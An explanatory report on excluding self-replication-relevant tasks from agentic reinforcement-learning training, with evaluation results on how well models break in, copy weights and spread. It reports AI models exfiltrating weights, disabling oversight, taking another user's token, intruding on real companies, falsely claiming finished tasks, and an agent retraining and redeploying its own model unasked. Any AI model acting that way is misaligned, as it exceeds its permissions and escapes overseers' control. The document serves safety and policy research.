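# Excluding replication-relevant tasks from agentic reinforcement-learning environments

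## Training agents by reward, and what self-replication requires

An AI agent is a language model joined to a harness, the software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and keep working. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Most of the tasks are ordinary engineering and office work, but some build skills that an agent could also use to copy itself onto another machine and keep running there without its developer's consent.

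One proposal for limiting an AI agent's ability to self-replicate is to leave four kinds of task out of its training environments and give no reward for them: copying model weights, staying on a machine, harvesting credentials, and acquiring compute without permission.

### From pretraining to practice

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, including whole software projects with their histories of changes, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Such a model has almost certainly been trained on a good deal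 of text about servers, networks and passwords before any training by reward begins.

Next, the model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate examples of good work. Reinforcement learning comes after that. Its basic unit is the environment, which consists of a task, the tools the model may use, and a grader that scores the result. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout, and the score is called the reward.

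*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a coding rollout at Amazon, and other developers' coding environments work similarly. A worker program picks up a task, such as a bug report for an open-source project, and the project's code from before the fix. It then requests a sandbox, a disposable computer that already has the software the project needs. Inside the sandbox, the model runs commands, edits files, reads the errors and tries again over many turns. When it stops, the training program extracts the model's changes and applies them to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox, where the project's tests run and produce the reward. The system deletes both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner, the program that updates the model's weights.

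The tests check only the finished code, so a reward reinforces every action the agent took to produce it, including any bad ones.

A single score teaches little, because what counts is whether an attempt went better or worse than usual. The model therefore attempts each task several times. Sixteen is a common choice, both in the 1,000-task run that *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes and in NVIDIA's much larger ones. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, use a simple rule for comparing the attempts. Each rollout has an advantage, the amount by which the update favours or disfavours it, and this is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

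advantage of rollout i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training adjusts the weights to make the passing rollouts more likely. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the training program drops it.

A model therefore learns nothing from a task it never solves. Several of the 18 people in the field whom Barber and Denain consulted for the research group Epoch AI said a model should solve a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. This kind of training mostly amplifies what a model can already do occasionally, so excluding a replication task would matter most while the model sometimes solves it. The model would learn nothing from the task if it always failed or always succeeded.

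### Who builds the tasks, and how many a run uses

Developers build some environments themselves and buy others. The sellers that Barber and Denain list include specialised start-ups and older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. Software companies probably also help build practice versions of their own products. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Some suppliers sell the same tasks to several developers, and they don't always know what the buyer does with them. A rule about the content of tasks would have to cover all of these producers.

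Published task counts reach the hundreds of thousands. Xiaomi lists 320,000 agent tasks in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*: 120,000 in coding, 150,000 in search and 50,000 in general tool use. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says it trained its M2.5 model in "hundreds of thousands" of environments.

Rollouts are even more numerous, since the model attempts each task many times. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a main reinforcement-learning stage with batches of 8,192 and 16 rollouts per task. The later stages start from the model after 120 updates. If the batch size counts rollouts, as it does elsewhere in the document, those updates used about 983,000 rollouts. Not all were agentic, because the stage also included tasks such as competitive programming problems. NVIDIA then trained a branch of the model further on only command-line, software and search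 tasks, with 1,024 rollouts per update and up to two hours per rollout.

Yan and colleagues at Amazon count 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 coding runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 a run. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it needs millions of sandboxes running at the same time.

### What a replicating model would need

Self-replication, in the strict sense, means that a model puts a working copy of itself on another machine and that the copy can do the same. The second condition distinguishes a process that can spread from a single act of copying.

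The idea entered AI safety testing under a longer name, "autonomous replication and adaptation". It goes back to a 2023 report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, written at ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which has since become the independent evaluator METR. By their definition, a system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

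- make money, by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The researchers worried that it would be much harder to put an upper limit on the harm a system might do once it could replicate outside human control. They tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks related to this ability. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers suspected that fine-tuning could improve the ability even if it was aimed at something else.

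The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a later collection of tests, uses a narrower breakdown: obtaining the weights, replicating onto new compute, obtaining resources, and persistence. Adaptation is no longer a separate category. The four activities named in the exclusion proposal overlap with this list but don't match it exactly.

Self-replication requires copying the model's weights because the model cannot run without them. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion weights, which take up about 300 gigabytes at one byte each. The developer of a closed model keeps these files behind access controls, while openly published weights can simply be downloaded. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left weight theft out of their threshold so that the threshold would remain useful for judging risk after a leak.

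A model of that size also needs expensive processors. Unsanctioned compute acquisition means obtaining processing power that nobody authorised the agent to use. The agent might break into other people's machines, or open an account under a false identity and pay with money it has raised. The AI Security Institute tests skills needed for the second method, such as signing up for a cloud account and getting past a simple identity check.

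Credential harvesting means collecting passwords, keys and access tokens that nobody gave the agent for its task. Credentials protect nearly everything else an agent would need to replicate itself. A key found on one machine may give access to the storage that holds the model's weights, to another machine, or to a stranger's cloud account. The Institute's breakdown doesn't list credential harvesting separately, presumably because it is a means of achieving the things the breakdown does list.

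Persistence means keeping a program running on a machine through restarts and attempts to remove it. A copy that disappears at the first reboot is of little use for self-replication. The 2023 tasks included a mild version, in which the agent had to make its own harness restart within five minutes of a crash or server reboot. The AI Security Institute uses a stricter standard, which includes evading a return to human control for extended periods.

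The four steps leave out deployment, which is also necessary and involves installing the software on the new machine, loading the weights and getting the copy working. The Institute treats deployment as a separate capability, but it is also everyday cloud engineering. Kinniment and colleagues tested it by asking agents to set up a small open model on a rented server, which many people do for reasons unrelated to self-replication.

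### Capability and propensity, excluding and penalising

A model's capability to replicate, meaning whether it could if it tried, is separate from its propensity, meaning how inclined it is to try. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure capability alone, so when an agent refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would proceed, then let the agent continue. One run of a phishing task contained ten such refusals, about 6 percent of the agent's actions. Replacing refusals this way is a form of elicitation, which means trying to find the most a model can do.

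Models in experiments have tried to disable oversight and exfiltrate their own weights. The AI Security Institute concludes that a lack of capability, more than a lack of motive, may be preventing replication in the wild. If that is right, a measure that limits capability is worthwhile even for a developer who trusts its model's intentions today.

Exclusion is a measure of this kind, because it removes the practice in the expectation that the skill will stay weaker. Penalising instead keeps the task in the collection and reduces the model's reward for the forbidden act. In Mehta and Chen's tool-use tasks, for example, the agent works inside a simulated company and receives zero or negative reward if it changes something that must stay the same. This should teach the model to hold back, at least in settings that resemble the practice, but there is no obvious reason why it should erase the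 skill.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA did something closer to exclusion when it prepared imitation examples for an earlier model. It filtered out recorded coding attempts in which the agent had used certain commands in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, including those that fetch code from elsewhere or send it out. The model did not learn to imitate those attempts, but the filter did not penalize it for them either.

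Excluding a task is different from withholding reward for a behavior within it, because withholding reward can penalize the behavior. Suppose a coding task stays in the collection, and the grader gives zero to any rollout that harvests a credential along the way. If some of the other rollouts pass, zero is below the group's average, so the harvesting rollout gets a negative advantage and the update makes harvesting less likely. Excluding the task means removing it entirely, so that it causes no update in either direction and the model keeps whatever it has learned from pretraining and the remaining tasks.

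### Something concrete to forbid

The proposal appeals most to people who have to draft rules, because a list of forbidden tasks looks far more concrete than a ban on training models to replicate themselves. Such a ban forbids a purpose, which is hard to find in a training run made of several hundred thousand small tasks, many of them from outside suppliers. But every task comes with an instruction and a grader, so a developer could search the collection and remove whatever matches the list, and an inspector could in principle repeat the search. Removing the tasks also requires no new training method.

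Ordinary work draws on the same skills as self-replication. Cloud engineers routinely copy large files between servers, make programs restart after a crash, manage keys and rent processors. A model trained on their work may gain the ability to replicate even if its training excludes every forbidden task.

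## How well current models replicate, stage by stage

Leaving a kind of task out of training can reduce a model's ability to replicate only at steps where the model still fails and where practice would have made it fail less often. Early tests measured each step separately. In 2026, researchers also ran the whole sequence, from break-in to working copy, and counted how many attempts got past each step.

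### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 families, covering all four capabilities in the Institute's breakdown. The tasks run in a sandbox, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. Of the seven leading models the Institute tested, the best scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when counting only the hardest version of each.

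Those scores use a generous measure called pass@10, which is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A p of 0.07 already gives 52 percent, so a model could reach the 50 percent mark on a task and still fail more than nine tries in ten. This generous measure is still useful for judging exclusion, because a task above the 50 percent mark is well past the 2 or 3 percent success rate at which reinforcement learning starts to work. So by the spring of 2025, a developer could probably have trained the best model on many of these tasks and seen it improve.

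Models did best when the task had a well-defined interface. They navigated compute providers' websites, rented machines of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency transactions. They failed the identity check completely, and struggled to get model weights past realistic defences and to set up agents that keep running. Some failures may have had little to do with ability, since models occasionally claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

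The Institute concludes that a model that can't do the component tasks in such tests probably can't replicate, but that a model that can do all of them might still fail to put them together.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success on the Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The Institute cautions that this improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

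### From break-in to working copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade, 2026) tests the whole sequence. In the main experiments, each run used two simulated machines on an isolated network. The agent worked on the first machine. The second hosted a small web application with one planted weakness, which the agent could exploit to read the machine's login details. The agent's instructions were to take full control of the second machine and get a language model working there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

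The open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied their own weights, their harness and the software that serves the model. One agent took over the target machine, then started a second agent to do the copying. This kept the first from running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B (119 gigabytes) instead. Their results therefore show how well they can install a model on a machine they have broken into, which falls short of self-replication.

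Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs it did not refuse. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of runs. Among the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent on a single data-centre processor that rents for a dollar or two an hour.

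These rates leave out refusals, which is reasonable for a measure of capability. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6's rate to 72 percent and GPT-5.4's to 15 percent. Refusals are not a very dependable barrier. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 percent against one group of later targets. The researchers attribute the 78 percent figure to the appearance of a target's name in the prompt.

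Self-replication in the strict sense also requires that the copy can copy itself. Air and colleagues launched copies of Qwen3.5-122B against further targets, and the copies produced another working copy in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from one prompt on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without anyone intervening.

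The targets were easy. Each had a single weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, such as intrusion detection. Real web applications also rarely expose the login details of the machine they run on. The break-in rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models could break into real networks.

### Success as a product of stages

An attempt succeeds only if it gets through every stage, so the overall success rate is a product:

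P(working copy) = P(control) × P(files located, given control) × P(working copy, given files located)

Qwen3.5-122B makes a convenient example. Of the 47 runs it did not refuse, 30 gained full control of the target (64 percent), 12 went on to locate the model files (26 percent) and 9 produced a copy that answered (19 percent). Dividing each count by the one before it gives the rate for each stage:

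30/47 × 12/30 × 9/12 = 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.19

If exclusion halved any one of these rates, overall success would fall from 19 percent to a little under 10. A model that can keep trying would then need about ten attempts per copy instead of five. Air and colleagues put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so with enough vulnerable machines in reach, the halving would delay the model by a few hours. The halving would matter more if targets were scarce or if each failure risked alerting somebody.

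Practice at any one stage can raise overall success only so far, because no stage's success rate can exceed 1. This also limits what exclusion can prevent. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded overall 19 percent of the time. That would have been 26 percent if it had always finished the copying once it had located the files, and 30 percent if it had always broken in. Raising the middle stage's rate from 0.40 to 1 would have helped most, bringing overall success to 48 percent.

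But the middle stage is only partly about model files. In 15 of the 30 runs with full control, the second agent never started. It located the files in 12 of the other 15. The largest loss was at the handoff between the two agents. Handing off work is a general agentic skill, and the loss was partly a product of how the researchers set up the experiment, so a rule against replication tasks would hardly affect it. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after the handoff mostly to overfull contexts and file transfers that timed out, which they distinguish from limits of capability.

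These estimates are rough. With 47 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall rate is about 10 to 33 percent, and the estimate for the last stage is based on only 12 runs. The calculation also assumes that a change at one stage doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful when several stages require the same skills.

### Mostly systems administration

The Claude and GPT models almost never failed at breaking in. The table shows how many runs reached each stage of Air and colleagues' experiment, excluding refusals.

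| Model | Runs | Full control | Weights copied | Server started | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
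| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only 8. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 copied them in every run in which it had control. GPT-5 copied them 20 times but never got a server started. Almost all of the improvement from 6 to 81 percent came in the stages after the break-in.

The work at that stage is systems administration. The agent finds a large set of files, checks that the other machine has the disk space and processors for them, copies them across, installs and starts the serving software, and fixes errors until the model responds. People who host open-weight models routinely do this, with permission. Opus 4.5 had an odd result, starting the server in 26 runs and getting a response in 6, but even that looks like an ordinary debugging problem.

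The counts don't show how the newer models learned to do this. Their developers may have trained them on tasks that involve moving and serving models, or general practice at long command-line jobs may have been enough. If general practice was enough, most of the improvement would have happened even if those tasks had been excluded. Either way, Opus 4.6 has little room left to improve against these targets, and more capable models have come out since.

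The open-weight models failed more often at the start. Qwen3.6-27B failed to get the login details in 20 of 48 runs, but gained full control in the other 28. Credential harvesting is on the exclusion list, so leaving tasks out might make a difference at this stage. However, getting the login details in this experiment also required finding and using the planted weakness, and the counts don't separate the two skills.

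Comparisons between the Qwen models also need care. The 27B model outperformed a model more than four times its size, but it ran in a different harness, and its handoff to the second agent worked in 27 of 28 runs. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B are easier to compare because they are the same size and ran in the same harness. Qwen3.5-35B gained control in 9 of 25 runs and never copied anything, while Qwen3.6-35B produced working copies in 4 of 31.

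### Small models on cheap devices

The need for expensive processors limits where a copy can run. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examines whether small models can do without them. The two Anthropic researchers asked a model with 9 billion weights to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight.

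They also split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 gigabytes of memory. It worked, but *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour, which is very slow for an agent that has to read error messages.

Researchers tested spreading on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They put an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on one of them and told it to set up a working model on each of the others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the single steps but made mistakes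 when combining them. This is unsurprising, because ten independent steps that each work 90 percent of the time all succeed only 35 percent of the time.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. This is a fair criticism of the more alarming headlines. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound and say they don't have a full rogue replicator. But removing the password is also useful, because it sets the break-in rate to roughly 1 and lets the researchers measure the other stages of replication. GLM-5.2 completed those stages in four of five trials, though that is a tiny sample.

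Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The two think a worm of this kind would spread slowly, doubling every few days, and would be hard to shut down because it has no central point of control.

### Skill that is not in the weights

A model that never practised a task in training could still get better at it after it had begun to spread, which is a problem for any measure that works through training. In the Anthropic study, small models wrote notes for the copies that came after them. Nolan reports that the first generation completed the setup task 45 percent of the time and later generations up to 84 percent. The weights stayed the same, but the later copies had a record of what earlier ones had learned.

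A harness can supply missing knowledge too. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They suspected that small models made good enough decisions and had done badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked knowledge. So they wrote a harness that recorded discoveries and gave the model relevant technical information when it needed it.

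The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. On average, it took over 23.1 machines (about 70%) and replicated to 20.4 of those (about 88%). In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 9 (30%) of the 30 runs where it gained control.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Guan and colleagues' worm had a week to work and, on a machine without a suitable processor, installed only the agent software, which queried a copy of the model elsewhere. Still, the gap suggests that a purpose-built harness can make up for much of what a small model lacks. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, using published advisories it read during the run, which no choice of training tasks could have withheld.

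### The stages with the most room left

A model replicating in the real world would face several stages that these experiments skipped or made easy, and each would further reduce its overall chance of success. A closed model would first have to exfiltrate its own weights. In the Palisade runs, the weights were unprotected on the agent's own machine, but in RepliBench, models struggled once the defences became more realistic.

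The model would also have to find a machine to run on. Air and colleagues named the target in the prompt and made sure it had the right processors. They think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such processors is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Renting machines avoids that problem, but then the model needs money and may have to pass an identity check, which every model in RepliBench failed. The AI Security Institute expected better image generators to change that result fairly soon.

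The evidence on persistence is older and more limited. Air and colleagues' last milestone is a response from the copy, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding its activity. RepliBench did test persistence, and in April 2025 models still had trouble setting up agents that would last. Models have since become much better at copying and installing, so persistence may no longer be hard for them either.

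## Which training tasks an exclusion would cover

Deciding which replication tasks to exclude is hard, because each of the four activities on the list is much the same as ordinary work that is done with permission.

### The ordinary twins

These twins are common in published training collections. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,567 command-line environments for reinforcement learning, generated from help forums, data-science notebooks and lists of shell commands. System administration accounts for 35.8 percent of the tasks and machine learning for 12.2 percent. In one task, the agent installs, configures and starts the web server nginx. Qwen3-8B passed one of that task's eight tests before training on the collection and all eight afterwards. Other tasks involve systemd, the Linux program that starts services and can restart them after a crash. The prompts for generating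 tasks also mention backups, synchronizing directories, and rules about who may run commands as an administrator.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes about 264,000 synthetic examples of terminal work. The skills involved include process management, network configuration and authentication. Many tasks combine three to five skills, so an excluded activity could easily be one part of a longer task. NVIDIA trained models to imitate these examples, so a rule that covered only reinforcement learning would leave them in. *Endless Terminals* (2026), a set of machine-generated tasks for reinforcement learning, includes security scanning as a category.

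Commercial developers usually disclose less, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in some detail a training run of more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. The run's terminal tasks, some bought from vendors and some generated, cover 20 subject categories and 182 narrower domains. Reflection mentions system administration, machine learning and cybersecurity among the kinds of work an agent can do through a shell.

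The public examples of cloud-computing tasks are tests. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), an agent created a virtual machine (a rented share of a computer) on Microsoft's cloud by writing configuration code and then running it, which took two steps on average. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) tests models on code that sets up resources in Amazon's cloud. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) covers 58 Amazon services, including virtual machines, automatic scaling (adding machines as demand grows), and access management (controlling who may use what).

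| Activity | Form to exclude | Ordinary twin | Where the twin appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | A model copies its own weights to a machine that its developer has not approved | Moving a company's model to another server and starting it there | In parts: file copying, machine learning and server start-up in Shen and colleagues |
| Persistence | An agent keeps itself running against its operator's wishes | Setting a service to restart after a crash | systemd tasks in Shen and colleagues |
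| Credential harvesting | An agent collects keys that nobody gave it | Storing and replacing keys, and setting who may use them | Authentication and access control in Pi and colleagues; access management in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* |
| Unsanctioned compute acquisition | An agent obtains processors that nobody authorised it to use | Creating machines on the company's own cloud account | *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*; *SWE-InfraBench*; *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* |

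The match is loosest for weights, where only parts of the counterpart appear, and very close for the other three. The technical steps can be identical in both forms, which differ mostly in who asked for the work, who owns the machine and who issued the key.

### Three ways to write the rule

A rule can go by the task's stated goal, by the actions the agent takes, or by whether those actions were authorised.

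A goal rule excludes a task if its instruction asks for a listed activity or its grader rewards one. This is the easiest rule to apply because a developer can apply it before training. Some developers already have task labels that would help. For example, Reflection AI gives each terminal task up to 460 tags, some of which describe its intent, and a task can have several intents.

An action rule excludes a task if the agent performs a listed action while attempting it, whatever the purpose. Applying the rule requires running the task, and the agent may perform a listed action in some rollouts but not others. The developer can then drop the whole task or only the rollouts that include a listed action.

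An authorisation rule covers a listed action only if the agent had no permission to take it. This rule is the closest to what people mean when they object to credential harvesting or unsanctioned compute, since both terms imply a lack of permission.

### Moving a company's model to a new server

Suppose an agent receives this task: the company's support assistant runs on an old machine, so move its model to the new GPU server and check that it still answers. (GPUs are the processors that large models usually run on.)

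The agent reads an access key from the company's secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and keys. It logs in to the new server, checks the disk space and copies the weights. It then installs the serving software and sets it to restart after a crash. If the server doesn't exist yet, the agent also has to create one on the company's cloud account. This routine job can therefore involve counterparts of all four activities.

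The goal rule keeps the task because its stated goal is a migration. The authorisation rule also keeps it, because the company owns the model and the server and gave the agent the key. The action rule removes it, along with every other task in which an agent copies weights to another machine.

Small changes to the story separate the rules further:

| Version of the task | Goal rule | Action rule | Authorisation rule |
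|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves the model with the key it was given | Keeps | Removes | Keeps |
| The key doesn't work on the new server, and the agent uses a colleague's key that it comes across | Keeps | Removes | Removes |
| The new server belongs to another company, which the instruction leaves out | Keeps | Removes | Removes, if the inspector knows who owns the server |
| The instruction tells the agent to copy its own weights to a server it has no right to use | Removes | Removes | Removes |
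| The same copying is a security exercise to which the server's owner has agreed | Removes | Removes | Keeps |

The goal rule misses whatever the agent does on the way to an innocent goal, especially when the instructions are short. Reflection AI deliberately varies how much detail its task descriptions include, and the looser ones omit requirements that an agent could infer from context. For example, a request to get the assistant running on the new machine can leave out weights, keys and restarts. The grader may not help either, because checking that the server program comes back after being stopped could be a test of good maintenance or of persistence.

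The action rule excludes the task with the colleague's key, but it also excludes the honest migration. Which tasks it covers also depends on how the actions are described. Almost every deployment reads a key from somewhere, so a rule against reading keys would exclude far more than harvesting. A rule against copying weights between machines would miss an agent that downloads an open-weight model to the new machine. It would also miss the worm that Guan and colleagues built when, as sometimes happened, the worm installed only its agent software and queried a model elsewhere.

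The authorisation rule gives the most sensible answers in the first four versions but is weakest on the security exercise. The owner's consent makes the exercise acceptable, but a model that practises copying itself to a server gets the same practice with or without that consent. Authorisation matters a good deal for propensity, because rewarding an agent for taking a colleague's key could teach it that this is an acceptable way to finish a job. It matters much less for capability, which exclusion is supposed to limit.

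### Permission is usually missing from the log

To apply the authorisation rule, an inspector needs to know who owns the server, who issued the key and what the person giving the instruction was entitled to ask for, and the commands don't show any of this. Copying files to a server looks the same whether the server belongs to the company or to a stranger, and an administrator's key works equally well for an agent that was never meant to have it.

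Authorisation is harder to judge in practice environments because the server is a disposable sandbox, the colleague is fictional, and the developer has in effect permitted everything that happens there. An action can be unauthorised only within the task's story, and only if the author wrote the relevant facts into it. If a task consists of some files, a short instruction and a set of tests, there may be no fact about whose key the agent used.

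Sometimes the agent's own reasoning settles the matter. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for leading AI developers, describes an agent that acquired authentication tokens while doing a routine task. The agent noted in its reasoning that one of them belonged to another user, which is good evidence for an inspector who can read it. If the agent had used the token without comment, the log would have looked much like that of any program logging in.

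Agents can also be wrong about what they are allowed to do. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a security exercise on Irregular's infrastructure, according to press accounts collected in the *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026). A fault had given the model internet access, and the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini stopped each time it recognized that the target was real. Until then, it had assumed its actions were part of the exercise, and an inspector with the same information would probably have agreed.

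### A repair that replaced the agent's own model

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which nobody had clearly decided what the agent was allowed to do. Two instances of a single open-weight model loaded the same weights. One ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent had to maintain.

The application translated plain requests into a query language that the researchers had invented. It initially scored 0 percent on a set of test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment.

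The agent traced the problem to the model. It fine-tuned the model and deployed the new version, which future instances of the agent would also run on. In further tests, a model updated in this way could reproduce sensitive information from its training data without access to the original source. Another update removed a refusal the model had learned earlier.

The set-up made fine-tuning a natural choice, because the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, and training is a reasonable way to teach a model a language it has never seen. Agents proposed it less often when there was a clear fix within the application itself. Still, capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

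In response to an ordinary bug report, the agent produced and deployed a new set of weights. This takes some of the same skills as copying weights, the nearest item on the exclusion list. It was not self-replication, because the agent did not put a working copy of itself on another machine.

The goal rule would keep this task, because its only goal is correct answers. An action rule would catch the change if it covered replacing a model's weights as well as copying them. It is unclear whether the authorisation rule would exclude the task. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering but can together produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. The researchers had given the agent access to everything it used, but access does not imply permission, and the instruction did not specify whether the agent could change the model.

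In a training run, a grader that checked only the application's answers would have rewarded the replacement. To exclude such cases, a developer would have to inspect what the agent did or design the environment so that the agent could not access the weights.

### A narrow rule or a broad one

A narrow rule would exclude only tasks whose evident purpose is forbidden, such as spreading to machines without permission, resisting removal or collecting other people's keys. The best argument for it is that developers would give up little useful training, because hardly any customer needs an agent to do these things. An agent that manages servers should be able to restart one, but it has no ordinary reason to practise resisting shutdown by its operator.

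The narrow rule also covers some of the steps that were hardest for models in the AI Security Institute's tests, such as getting weights past realistic defences. These tests could become training tasks quite easily. Pi and colleagues note that adapters, which wrap existing datasets as terminal tasks, can help produce training data as well as benchmarks. A narrow rule would stop a developer from turning a replication test into training data this way, which seems worthwhile even if the effect on capability is small.

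Shen and colleagues take a similar precaution. They draw their tasks from public, non-sensitive sources, partly because they recognise that people could misuse better terminal agents for unauthorised access. This makes a task built around a break-in less likely, but it does not limit practice at configuring servers, which is the purpose of much of the collection.

The case for a broad rule is that if the aim is a model that is worse at replicating, the purpose of the practice hardly matters. A model that has practiced moving model weights between servers with permission can do the same without permission. In the Palisade experiment, almost all of Claude's improvement came after the break-in, in copying weights and getting a server to work. A narrow rule would leave most practice of that kind in place, so only a rule that also covers authorized tasks has much chance of slowing improvement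 in these skills.

Excluding system administration and machine learning tasks from Shen and colleagues' collection would remove nearly 2,200 tasks, or 48 percent of it. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard test of terminal agents, Pi and colleagues count nine tasks in system administration, eight in security and four in model training. Together these make up 21 of the 89 tasks, or 24 percent. *unix-ctf* (2026) instead classifies tasks by whether they test competence with Unix itself or coding in a terminal. Across six terminal benchmarks and collections, it finds that the Unix share rarely exceeds 30 percent.

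These shares are only a rough guide, because many system administration tasks involve none of the four activities and some twins are probably filed under software engineering. An action rule would be more precise than a ban on whole categories. It would still remove a lot of legitimate work, so a developer that sells agents to companies that run servers would have reason to object.

The rule can be broader for some of the four activities than for others. Keys and restart settings come up in so much server work that excluding every task that involves them would be hard to justify, so an authorisation rule suits them better. Moving model weights is more specialised, so a developer could exclude all of it, authorised or not, and probably lose far fewer tasks, although AI companies may want their agents to be good at it. The model would still practise moving large files and starting servers in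 tasks about databases, backups and websites.

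## How the tasks would be taken out of a training run

After choosing a rule, a developer has to apply it to several hundred thousand tasks and perhaps a million rollouts. People can read only a tiny fraction of these, so automated tools do most of the screening, and they make mistakes.

### Listing the environments

The developer first needs a single list of every environment in the run, with each one's instruction, grader, tools and network access. For a bought environment, the supplier's description is not enough. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models got into real third parties' systems during security exercises. One outside partner had built all the environments involved. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. These environments were used for testing, not training, but a training environment can also differ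 from its description.

For machine-generated tasks, the list should also include the prompts that generated them, because a single prompt can produce thousands of similar tasks.

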